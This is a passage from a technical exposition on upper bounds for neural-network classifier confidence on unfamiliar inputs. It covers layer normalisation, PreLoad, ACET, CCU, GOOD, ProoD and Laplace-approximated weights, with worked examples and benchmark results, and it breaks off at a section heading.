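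Along a path through a ReLU network's outer region, the values entering the normalisation have the form $\delta u + c$, where $u$ depends on the path's direction. As δ grows, $c$ becomes negligible and the normalised features approach the normalised version of $u$, provided that the entries of $u$ are not all equal. The asymptotic confidence is therefore a fixed number for each direction, from 1/K up to the ceiling. A tester can find it by doubling δ until the logits stop changing.

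If the normalisation comes earlier in the network, the logits remain bounded, but each later layer can stretch the features by up to its largest singular value. Three further layers that each stretch by up to 3 would multiply $R$ by 27, before counting their biases. The argument fails if a skip connection carries unnormalised values around the normalisation to the output.

### What training adds to the guarantee

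The ceiling above depends on the weights, so nobody can compute it before training. But Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the training data alone can bound the output of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error.

Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at two inputs:

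$$\Theta(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle$$

A training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays fixed during training. The trained network's output, averaged over random initialisations, is then a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \Theta(x, x_i)$ over the training inputs, with weights $\alpha_i$ that do not depend on $x$. The averaged output can therefore grow without bound far from the data only if the kernel does.

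In a fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation, $\Theta(\delta x, x_i)$ grows in proportion to δ when $x$ and $x_i$ have a positive dot product. In Theorem 3.1, Ziomek and colleagues state that some finite training set makes the average output unbounded. They construct a set in which all pairs of inputs have positive dot products and at least one target is nonzero. They expect such data to be rare in very high dimensions, where most pairs are nearly at right angles. That is doubtful for uncentred images, because pixel values are never negative, so any two images with a nonzero pixel in the same position have a positive dot product.

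If the network has one layer normalisation anywhere, $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$ (Theorem 3.2), so the weighted sum is bounded for every training set (Theorem 3.3).

The formula they print for the bound is not safe to use, though. Consider a single training input with target 4, and a network that starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, for which $\Theta(x, x)$ equals $C$ everywhere. The formula gives a bound of 2, yet the trained network outputs 4 at that input. The error lies in how the proof bounds its factors, including the length of the vector of targets, which it gets wrong once targets exceed 1. Bounding each factor directly gives

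$$|\mathbb{E} f(x)| \le \frac{N\, C \max_i |y_i|}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $y_i$ are the targets and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. In the example this bound is exactly 4. It becomes very large when two training inputs nearly coincide, because $\lambda_{\min}$ is then close to zero.

Ziomek and colleagues also show why the training process matters. Without assumptions about it, no single bound covers all the layer-normalised networks that fit the data (Proposition 3.4). Their construction adds two huge constants to a layer, which can be illustrated with the four values $(1000, z, -z, -1000)$. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so for moderate $z$ the normalisation divides by nearly the same number each time, and the next layer can multiply it back. The result is

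$$\frac{1000\,z}{\sqrt{1000^2 + z^2}}$$

which is 9.9995 at $z = 10$ and levels off only near 1000. Each such network is bounded, but replacing 1000 by a larger constant raises the bound as far as one likes without spoiling the fit.

The theorem concerns an average over initialisations, and individual networks can give large outputs of opposite sign that cancel in the average. It also assumes squared error, whereas classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy. When a network can separate the training classes perfectly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, so there is no finite endpoint to which the formula could apply. For a particular trained classifier, the ceiling from $R$ and $W$ is the stronger statement because it requires neither infinite width nor an average.

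In experiments on three one-dimensional problems (a sine wave, a line and a parabola), finite ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the data. Adding layer normalisation before either or both hidden layers made the output level off.

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine properties, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On larger proteins, the share of variance explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.50 for each placement of layer normalisation, against 0.31 without it and 0.27 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. On proteins in the training size range, all the methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61. Layer normalisation also helped networks estimate age from photographs of people whose ethnic group was missing from the training data.

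All three experiments are regressions, so none of them measures confidence. Ziomek and colleagues add that a bounded prediction can be wrong. On the straight-line data, the unnormalised network extrapolates better.

### What this means for transformers

Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before the output layer, so their logits are bounded and their confidence cannot tend to 1. This bound has little practical value. With 768 features, $R$ is $\sqrt{768} = 27.7$, so with 1,000 classes whose weight vectors are up to 1 apart, the ceiling on confidence is within about a billionth of 1. Most implementations also multiply each normalised feature by a learned scale and add a learned shift, so $R$ has to account for the largest scale and the length of the shift.

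Ziomek and colleagues extend their result to GELU units and to a broad family of architectures, including some with attention, that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. The second extension does not quite cover a typical transformer, because a skip connection carries the unnormalised values past the first normalisation.

For networks that do fit it, the kernel has a revealing form. It depends on two inputs with $n$ coordinates only through

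$$S(x, x') = \frac{\langle x, x' \rangle / n + \sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{(\|x\|^2/n + \sigma_b^2)(\|x'\|^2/n + \sigma_b^2)}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ sets the size of the biases at initialisation. Take $x = (2, 1)$ and $\sigma_b = 1$. The similarity between $x$ and $10x$ is 0.88, and between $x$ and $\delta x$ it approaches 0.85 as δ grows. Even a million times farther out, the network therefore treats the input as a close relative of $x$. The Gaussian process in the first section behaved differently, because its covariance fell to zero with distance and the prediction returned to its starting value. Layer normalisation stops the prediction from growing but does nothing to make it neutral.

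### An extra class that outgrows the others

An ordinary extra class for unfamiliar inputs fails in some directions because its logit grows at the same rate as the rest. Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for that logit in a method they call PreLoad. The original classes keep logits that are linear in the features, while the extra class uses their squares:

$$f_k = \langle w_k, \varphi \rangle + b_k, \qquad f_{K+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i \varphi_i^2 + c, \qquad q_i > 0$$

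Writing each $q_i$ as the exponential of a free parameter keeps it positive during training. When the features grow in proportion to δ, the original logits grow at most in proportion to δ, while the extra logit grows with δ².

The toy network from the first section has features $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$, and its logits at $(2, 1)$ are $(2, 1, 0)$. Let the extra class have $q_1 = q_2 = 0.1$ and $c = -5$. Its logit at $(2, 1)$ is −4.5, so adding it hardly changes the other probabilities there. Farther along the path, the probability of class 1 rises to about 0.975 near δ = 4 and then falls. The extra class becomes more probable than class 1 at δ = 5.74, and by δ = 10 class 1 has a probability of about $10^{-11}$.

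Far from the training data, the probability of the extra class approaches 1, so any bound on confidence has to refer to the largest probability among the original classes. A system benefits from PreLoad only if it treats a prediction of the extra class as a rejection.

Theorem 4 of Rashid and colleagues states that no original class can have a probability that tends to 1, for any kind of feature extractor. They prove it by contradiction, but completing the square gives a number as well. For a single feature, $w\varphi_i - q_i\varphi_i^2$ is never larger than $w^2/(4q_i)$, so for every input

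$$f_k - f_{K+1} \le G_k = b_k - c + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{w_{ki}^2}{4 q_i}, \qquad p_k \le \sigma(G_k)$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $k$. For class 1 of the toy network, $G_1 = 5 + 2.5 = 7.5$ and the ceiling is 0.9994. As with layer normalisation, the ceiling also covers familiar inputs, so training will tend to push it close to 1.

### When the features stop growing

Theorem 6 is stronger. It states that, for ReLU features, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every path, and the proof shows that this probability tends to 1. The proof relies on the length of the features going to infinity. In the outer region the features are $\varphi(\delta x) = \delta V_\varphi x + a_\varphi$, so their length goes to infinity exactly when $V_\varphi x$ is not zero.

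Rashid and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that $V_\varphi x$ has no identical rows. As stated, the assumption rules out many ordinary networks. If the features come directly from a ReLU layer, two units that are off in the same outer region both have a row of zeros. But a much weaker condition is enough for the proof, because the quadratic logit exceeds the others as long as one feature grows. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds in most outer regions that violate its stated condition.

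The extra class fails where every feature is constant. In the toy network, both features are zero when both coordinates are negative, so the extra logit stays at −5 at any distance. The extra class has a probability of 0.002 there, and the network classifies the input as familiar. The original classes happen to tie at about one third each. If their biases were $(4, 0, 0)$, class 1 would have a probability of 0.96 at every distance, and Theorem 4 would still hold, because 0.96 is below 1. As the previous section showed, many fully connected networks have directions in which every feature is constant, although these are probably rare in wide networks.

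Layer normalisation causes the same failure in all directions. If the normalised features have no learned scale or shift, their squares add up to $d$. With equal weights $q_i = q$, the extra logit is then $qd + c$ for every input. Unequal weights let it vary, but only within fixed limits. An engineer who wants to add PreLoad to a transformer must therefore take the squared features from before the final normalisation, and check that they grow as inputs move away from the training data.

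To make that check, the tester also records the length of $\varphi(\delta x)$ at each doubling of δ in the path test from the previous section. If the length levels off, Theorem 6 does not apply on that path, and the tester should read the limiting probabilities directly.

### Results on far and on realistic inputs

The guarantee for inputs far from the training data follows from the formula for the extra logit, so it doesn't require training on unfamiliar examples. Rashid and colleagues added such examples to help with nearby inputs. They trained on the usual labelled images and 300,000 unrelated images labelled as the extra class, with a coefficient λ weighting the loss on the unrelated images. They either trained a network from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) or fine-tuned an ordinary network for 10.

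In their 2024 experiments at δ = 10,000, both versions had an FPR95 of 0 on all five image collections, for scaled noise and for random directions. Fine-tuning with an energy-based loss, an alternative method that also trains on unrelated images, had an FPR95 of 100% on four of the five.

For realistic inputs, the FPR95 figures are averages over six test sets per collection and five runs. The table covers networks trained from scratch. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

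| Training images | FPR95, ordinary network | FPR95, ordinary extra class | FPR95, PreLoad | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 77.3% | 71.9% |

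The ordinary extra class, trained on the same unrelated images, does about as well as PreLoad, so most of the improvement on realistic inputs seems to come from those images and not from the squared features. Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of score, since both methods rank inputs by the probability of the extra class, while the ordinary network ranks them by its confidence.

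The averages also include two kinds of synthetic noise. PreLoad rejected almost all of the uniform noise, but after training on CIFAR-100 it accepted 24.2% of a smoother kind, made by scrambling and blurring training images. Results varied on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. When trained on CIFAR-10, PreLoad accepted 27.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. When trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, PreLoad showed no gain, accepting 80.5% compared with 79.2% for the ordinary network. When trained on handwritten digits, PreLoad accepted 29.7% of handwritten letters, compared with 32.1% for the ordinary network.

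Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell substantially, from 77.3% to 71.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 76.8% but also raised the average FPR95 from 25.9% to 39.5%, and the fine-tuned network accepted 88.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

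## Adding a model of the inputs and certifying whole regions

PreLoad rejects inputs at δ = 10,000, but pixel values are bounded, so no valid image lies there. A network could satisfy every limit theorem in the previous section and still assign some class a confidence near 1 on every valid image. Image classifiers therefore need upper bounds on confidence that hold over regions inside the pixel range.

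### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues published a training method together with their theorem. Confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA, trains the network on labelled images and noise images at once, and penalises high confidence on the noise. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log c(z)\right]$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $z$ is a random noise image, $c(z)$ is the confidence on it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when the confidence is 1/K. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half were uniform noise, all blurred to give them some smooth structure.

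A network can learn to be uncertain on the noise images it sees and stay confident on others close by. Adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET, therefore replaces $\log c(z)$ with its largest value near $z$:

$$\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log c(u)$$

The condition means that no pixel of $u$ differs from the same pixel of $z$ by more than ε, which Hein and colleagues set to 0.3. They approximated the maximum with an attack that takes 40 small steps, each changing the pixels in a direction that raises the confidence.

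The table gives the mean maximum confidence of the 2018 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The third row shows their confidence under a stronger attack with 200 steps.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after the attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
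| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced the confidence on noise to its minimum, but the attack found nearly certain predictions on inputs close to the same noise images. ACET removed most of these predictions. Neither method changed the confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data than noise does. All three networks had test errors between 8.4% and 8.9%.

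Later methods mostly replace the noise with a large collection of unrelated photographs, an approach called outlier exposure. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still uses it, penalizing confidence on out-of-distribution inputs when training Bayesian networks, and evaluates the result by how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Why surviving an attack is not a certificate

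An attack produces one image and its confidence, which shows that the maximum confidence over the region is at least that high. An upper bound requires proof that no image in the region exceeds a given confidence. Attacks can also stall on unfamiliar inputs. If every unit in some layer is off, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even if a confident image is nearby.

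ACET's results show how much this matters. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test of scaled noise images clipped to the valid range, the ACET network trained on SVHN still gave half of them a confidence above 0.95. Meinke and Hein later trained ACET networks around uniform noise and attacked them in regions of a different shape, defined by a distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of noise images for SVHN and 64.5% for CIFAR-10.

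Results also varied between training runs and settings. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports an AUROC of 74.5% on attacked CIFAR-100 images for an ACET network trained on CIFAR-10. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports a corresponding AUROC of 4.0% after retraining ACET with a different network and a different set of unrelated images. It adds that training sometimes yields almost no robustness.

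### Mixing in a uniform prediction

Meinke and Hein's method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), builds the ceiling into the formula for the probabilities. It assumes that each input comes either from the training distribution or from a second distribution of unrelated inputs, for which the right prediction is uniform. Let $q_y(x)$ be an ordinary classifier's probability for class $y$, let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be models of the two densities, and let $\pi_{\text{in}}$ and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ be the prior probabilities of the two sources. Bayes' rule gives

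$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}}(x)\, q_y(x) + \pi_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\, \frac{1}{K}}{\pi_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\pi_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$ leaves only the prior-weighted ratio of the densities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x)\, q_y(x) + 1/K}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

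Nothing is known about $q_y$ on unfamiliar inputs except that it is at most 1. Putting in 1 gives $(r + 1/K)/(r + 1)$, which rises with $r$. If $r$ is now the largest ratio anywhere in a region, every input in the region satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) \le \frac{r + 1/K}{r + 1}$$

With K = 10, the ceiling is 0.109 at a ratio of 0.01, 0.55 at a ratio of 1, and 0.991 at a ratio of 100. The classifier can be a ReLU network whose own confidence tends to 1, because a small enough ratio still brings the mixed confidence close to 1/K. Mixing 1/K into every class probability with the same weight doesn't change their order, so the predicted class stays the same.

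### Bounding the density ratio

The ceiling is only useful if someone can bound $r$ over a region. Meinke and Hein model each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussian bumps, because the tails of a Gaussian have a simple form. Take one bump of each kind in one dimension, both centred on a training point, and let the priors be equal. The in-distribution bump has height 2 and width 1, and the out-of-distribution bump has height 1 and width 2. At a distance $d$ from the centre, the ratio is

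$$r = \frac{2e^{-d^2/2}}{e^{-d^2/8}} = 2e^{-3d^2/8}$$

which goes to zero because the wider bump decays more slowly. If every out-of-distribution bump is wider than every in-distribution bump, the same happens in any number of dimensions, and the confidence tends to 1/K in every direction. Meinke and Hein enforce this during training by keeping each out-of-distribution bump at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one.

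Their Theorem 3.1 also gives a finite distance beyond which every class probability is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. The printed distance is too short, because the last step of the proof drops a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In the example with K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives 2.63. The density ratio there is 0.15, so the confidence can reach 0.22, twice the stated limit of 0.11. When the two bumps share a centre with a training point, as here, the corrected condition is

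$$d \ge \theta \sqrt{\frac{2}{\theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1}\, \log\left(\frac{(K-1)A}{\varepsilon B}\right)}$$

where σ and $A$ are the width and height of the in-distribution bump, and θ and $B$ are those of the other. This gives 3.72, where the ceiling of 0.11 does hold. The general formula adds terms for the distances between centres and training points, and anyone who uses it should restore the missing factor in its last term. The limit of 1/K is unaffected.

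For a ball of radius $R$ around a point $x_0$, Corollary 3.1 takes the worst case for each bump separately. It moves every in-distribution centre closer by $R$ (but no closer than zero) and every out-of-distribution centre farther away by $R$. In the example, for a ball of radius 1 around a point at distance 5, the in-distribution density is at most its value at distance 4, and the out-of-distribution density is at least its value at distance 6. The ratio is at most 0.060, so the ceiling is 0.151. The true maximum is lower, because no single point is at both distances. At distance 4, the ratio is 0.005 and the ceiling is 0.104.

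Meinke and Hein used this bound to find the largest ball around each of 200 uniform noise images in which the confidence stays below 1.1/K. They then attacked other methods inside the same balls. On all five image collections, the attack found an input in every ball that an ordinary network classified with more confidence than its median on familiar images. The same was true of a network trained with outlier exposure. None of the balls contained a training or test image. CCU's test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, against 5.6% for the ordinary network, but CCU also gave 5.3% of the familiar test images a confidence below 0.11.

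The shape of these balls limits their use. Meinke and Hein measure distance relative to the covariance of the training images, so a change in a direction where those images hardly vary can count up to 1,000 times as much as the same change in another direction. A ball must therefore be very large to contain every possible change of 0.01 per pixel. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantee to cover such changes, the confidence ceilings around uniform noise were higher than the network's confidence on any familiar test image.

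### Densities that favour unfamiliar images

A density in pixel space can also be high on images unrelated to the training data. Hein and colleagues had avoided generative models for this reason, citing findings by Nalisnick and colleagues. Meinke and Hein acknowledge the same problem in more powerful generative models.

Their own simple densities have the same problem. Suppose, in 784 dimensions, that both Gaussians are centred on the average training image, with widths 1 and 2 and the usual normalisation. Samples from the narrower Gaussian lie about 28 units from the centre, but the ratio is highest at the centre itself, where it is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. The average of thousands of photographs is a grey blur, yet CCU would leave the classifier's confidence on it essentially unchanged. The ceiling on confidence stays above 0.99 out to a distance of 37.9, then falls below 0.11 by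 38.2, so it works well for distant inputs but gives no protection against strange inputs closer in. Mixtures with many centres follow the data better, but Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein still judge them too weak for complex images near the training data.

Dividing by a second density answers part of the objection, because the two values largely cancel when an image is so simple that any model of images would give it a high density. The blur shows that this isn't always enough. A poor density can make the ceiling too high to be useful, but the ceiling remains true because the bound uses the ratio that the system actually computes.

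Rashid and colleagues object that modelling the inputs is harder than classifying them. One reply is to fit the densities to learned features instead of pixels, although feature collapse can then give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Another is to skip the densities and train a classifier to tell familiar inputs from unrelated ones. A perfect classifier's logit $g(x)$ satisfies $e^{g(x)} = r(x)$, so it learns the ratio directly. A guarantee over a region then requires an upper bound on $g$ there, and $g$ is a neural network.

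### Passing intervals through a layer

Interval bound propagation computes such a bound by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose an input has two pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, and each may change by up to 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. A hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 3x_2 + 1)$$

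The largest possible $h_1$ uses the upper end of the range for each pixel with a positive weight and the lower end for each pixel with a negative weight, which gives $2(0.6) - 0.1 + 1 = 2.1$. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value, $2(0.4) - 0.3 + 1 = 1.5$. The same steps put $h_2$ between 0.7 and 1.5. Applying ReLU to both ends of a range gives the range after the ReLU, which is unchanged here because all four ends are positive.

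Let the output be $g = 1 - h_1 - 2h_2$. Both weights are negative, so the upper bound on $g$ uses the lower ends of the ranges for $h_1$ and $h_2$, which gives $1 - 1.5 - 2(0.7) = -1.9$. Substituting the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $g = -2 - 5x_2$, whose true maximum is −2.5. The bound is valid but loose, because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent when both depend on the same pixels. This looseness can build up from layer to layer. If a network was trained without using the bounds, the final ranges are often too wide to be useful.

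### Training against the bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues made the bound part of the training loss in a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). For each unrelated training image, GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits over the surrounding region. If $D_{kj}$ is the upper bound on $f_k - f_j$, with $D_{kk} = 0$, then everywhere in the region

$$p_k \le \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kj}}}$$

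Training reduces the largest of these differences, and the formula then gives a certified ceiling on the network's confidence for any new image. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has a ceiling of 22.7% around a photograph of a chimpanzee, valid for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel. This allows changes of up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an eight-bit image, which are hardly visible.

To summarise many such ceilings, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a guaranteed AUROC. They replace the confidence on each unfamiliar image with its ceiling and calculate the AUROC as usual. A value of 42% means that in 42% of pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the familiar one is certain to get the higher confidence, whatever an attacker does to the unfamiliar one within the region. Methods that provide no bound score zero.

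The 2020 results depended strongly on the task. Networks trained on SVHN had a guaranteed AUROC between 97% and 99% on three collections of photographs when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. Their accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary network. A network trained on handwritten digits separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

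CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because some of the unrelated training images showed CIFAR-10 classes. Enforcing low confidence ceilings on all the unrelated images also lowered the network's confidence on familiar photographs, and the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell to 70.0%, from 84.3% without the method. Enforcing the ceilings only on the 80% of images where they were lowest raised the ordinary AUROC to 85.6%, with a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. This network was 90.1% accurate, the same as an ordinary network of its design, but the design had to be shallow to keep the bounds tight, and standard deeper networks reach about 95%.

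### Separating the certificate from the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein avoid this loss of accuracy by certifying a separate small network. Their method, ProoD, trains a discriminator with the single output $g(x)$ to tell familiar from unrelated images, and uses it to mix an ordinary classifier with a uniform prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sigma(g(x))\, q_y(x) + \frac{1 - \sigma(g(x))}{K}$$

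This is CCU's formula with $r = e^{g(x)}$. If $\bar g$ is an upper bound on $g$ over the region, the ceiling is

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\, \sigma(\bar g)$$

In the example above, $\bar g = -1.9$ gives a ceiling of 0.217 for ten classes, while the true maximum of −2.5 would give 0.168. The certificate needs only one bound, however many classes there are, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

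The discriminator's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g(x)})$ for a familiar image $x$ and $\log(1 + e^{\bar g(z)})$ for an unrelated image $z$, where the upper bound $\bar g(z)$ replaces the output $g(z)$. A deep network for $q_y$ then trains on the mixed prediction while the discriminator stays fixed.

Before this second step, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to $g$, because the discriminator otherwise classifies too many familiar images as unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the ratio $r$ by 20. Adding 3 in the example would raise the bound from −1.9 to 1.1 and the ceiling from 0.217 to 0.775. A buyer therefore needs to know which constant was added when interpreting a ProoD certificate.

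The next table shows their 2021 results for CIFAR-10 networks tested against SVHN images, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The fourth column gives the AUROC after an attack.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GOOD (80% version) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
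| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD's guaranteed values and its values under attack are nearly equal, so a tighter method of computing the bound would barely improve the guarantee. The weak part is the discriminator, which on its own separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 62.9%. Most of ProoD's success on unaltered images comes from training the classifier with outlier exposure. The guaranteed AUROC was between 9% and 23% with 100 classes, and between 57% and 67% on larger photographs of animals tested against flowers, aircraft and cars.

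These averages don't establish a working threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no existing method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on FPR95 under attack. Each certificate also covers only small changes to one image. A tester can certify a thousand unfamiliar images, but a different unfamiliar image needs its own calculation and may have a high ceiling on confidence.

### ProoD's limit far from the data

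ProoD has a separate guarantee for inputs that can grow without limit. The discriminator's output weights are all negative, so we can write

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j w_j h_j(x), \qquad w_j > 0$$

where the $h_j$ are the values of its last hidden layer. A ReLU value is never negative, so in the outer region of a path δx, each $h_j$ either stays constant or grows in proportion to δ. If at least one grows, $g$ falls without limit, and the confidence tends to 1/K. In the two-pixel example, $g$ equals $-2 - \delta$ along the path through $(0.5, 0.2)$. At δ = 5 it is −7, and the ceiling is 0.101.

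Theorem 1 of Meinke and colleagues requires at least one $h_j$ to grow. The example breaks this condition in the direction $(-1, -1)$, where both hidden units switch off by δ = 1. The output is then $b = 1$, its highest possible value, and the ceiling stays at 0.758 however far the input moves. PreLoad fails in the same kind of region. The failure is worse for the discriminator in one respect, because it rates an image as most familiar when all the units in its last hidden layer are off.

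An image discriminator is less vulnerable to this than the toy network. The earlier construction of such directions needs a narrow first layer, but ProoD's CIFAR discriminator has about 131,000 first-layer units for 3,072 pixel values. Meinke and colleagues also used gradients to search for 100 directions that would keep $g$ high. Even in the worst of them, $\sigma(g)$ eventually fell to zero. An attack like this can miss directions where $g$ stays high, so a tester should record the growth of the last hidden layer, as with PreLoad.

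### Certificates from noise and from statistics

Random smoothing bounds confidence without looking inside the network. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies it to the confidence of classifiers of any architecture. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the input many times and averages the confidence. If the average is $\bar c$, then moving the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $R$ can raise it to at most

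$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar c) + \frac{R}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\bar c = 0.3$ and $s = 0.25$, the ceiling is 0.45 at a distance of 0.1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 moves it 0.55 units, and the ceiling there is 0.95. Smoothing is therefore a poor substitute for interval bounds when every pixel can change. Because the system estimates the average from samples, the certificate also holds only with high probability, and it applies to the averaged confidence, not to that of the original network.

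More recent work also uses "certified" for guarantees about error rates. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets a detector's threshold from a stream of unlabelled inputs and proves a limit on false alarms that holds with high probability. If at most 20% of the stream is unfamiliar and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, the rule chooses a threshold that flags at most 4% of the whole stream. At least 80 of every 100 inputs are familiar, so even if all 4 flagged inputs were familiar, the false alarm rate would be at most 4/80, or 5%.

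The proof requires no assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee catching them. If they make up 20% of the stream, flagging 4% of all inputs catches at most one in five of them. The rest pass, and the certificate does not bound the classifier's confidence on them.

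## Placing a Gaussian distribution over the weights

PreLoad, CCU and ProoD each require training an additional component. In 2020 Kristiadi and colleagues showed that it is possible to leave a trained network unchanged, treat its weights as uncertain, and average its predictions over that uncertainty. They represent the uncertainty with a Gaussian that approximates the Bayesian posterior over the weights given the training data. This gives two-class ReLU networks the limit below 1 on confidence mentioned in the first section.

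### Averaging a sigmoid over uncertain weights

The simplest version treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Let $\varphi$ be the feature vector that the rest of the network computes, and let the logit be $a = w^\top \varphi$, where $w$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit is then normal with mean $m = \mu^\top \varphi$ and variance $v = \varphi^\top \Sigma \varphi$. Averaging $\sigma(a)$ over this distribution gives the probability of class 1, but the integral has no closed form.

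The probit approximation gets around this by replacing the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The curve $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ has the same slope at zero as $\sigma(a)$, and the two never differ by more than 0.018. It is also easy to average. $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$. If $a$ is itself normal and independent of $Z$, the difference $Z - \sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$ is normal with mean $-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ and variance $1 + \pi v/8$, so it is negative with probability

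$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\pi/8}\; m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Swapping Φ back for the sigmoid gives the formula that the theorems use:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}$$

The confidence is $\sigma(|z|)$. In the first section's example, the logit had mean 3 and variance 3.7. The divisor is then 1.57, so $z$ is 1.92 and the confidence is 0.87, which matches the average given in that section.

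Because the divisor is always positive, $z$ has the same sign as $m$, so the decision boundary, where the confidence is one half, does not move (Proposition 2.2 of Kristiadi and colleagues). If μ is the trained weight vector, the averaged network predicts the same class as the original on every input, so its accuracy is the same.

This doesn't carry over to three or more classes. In their infinite-feature paper, Kristiadi and colleagues use a version of the formula that divides each logit by its own factor before the softmax. Mean logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances 10 and 0 become 1.35 and 2.5, which reverses their order. With only these two classes, the exact average would still favour the first, so the approximation itself can change a prediction.

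### Why the confidence levels off

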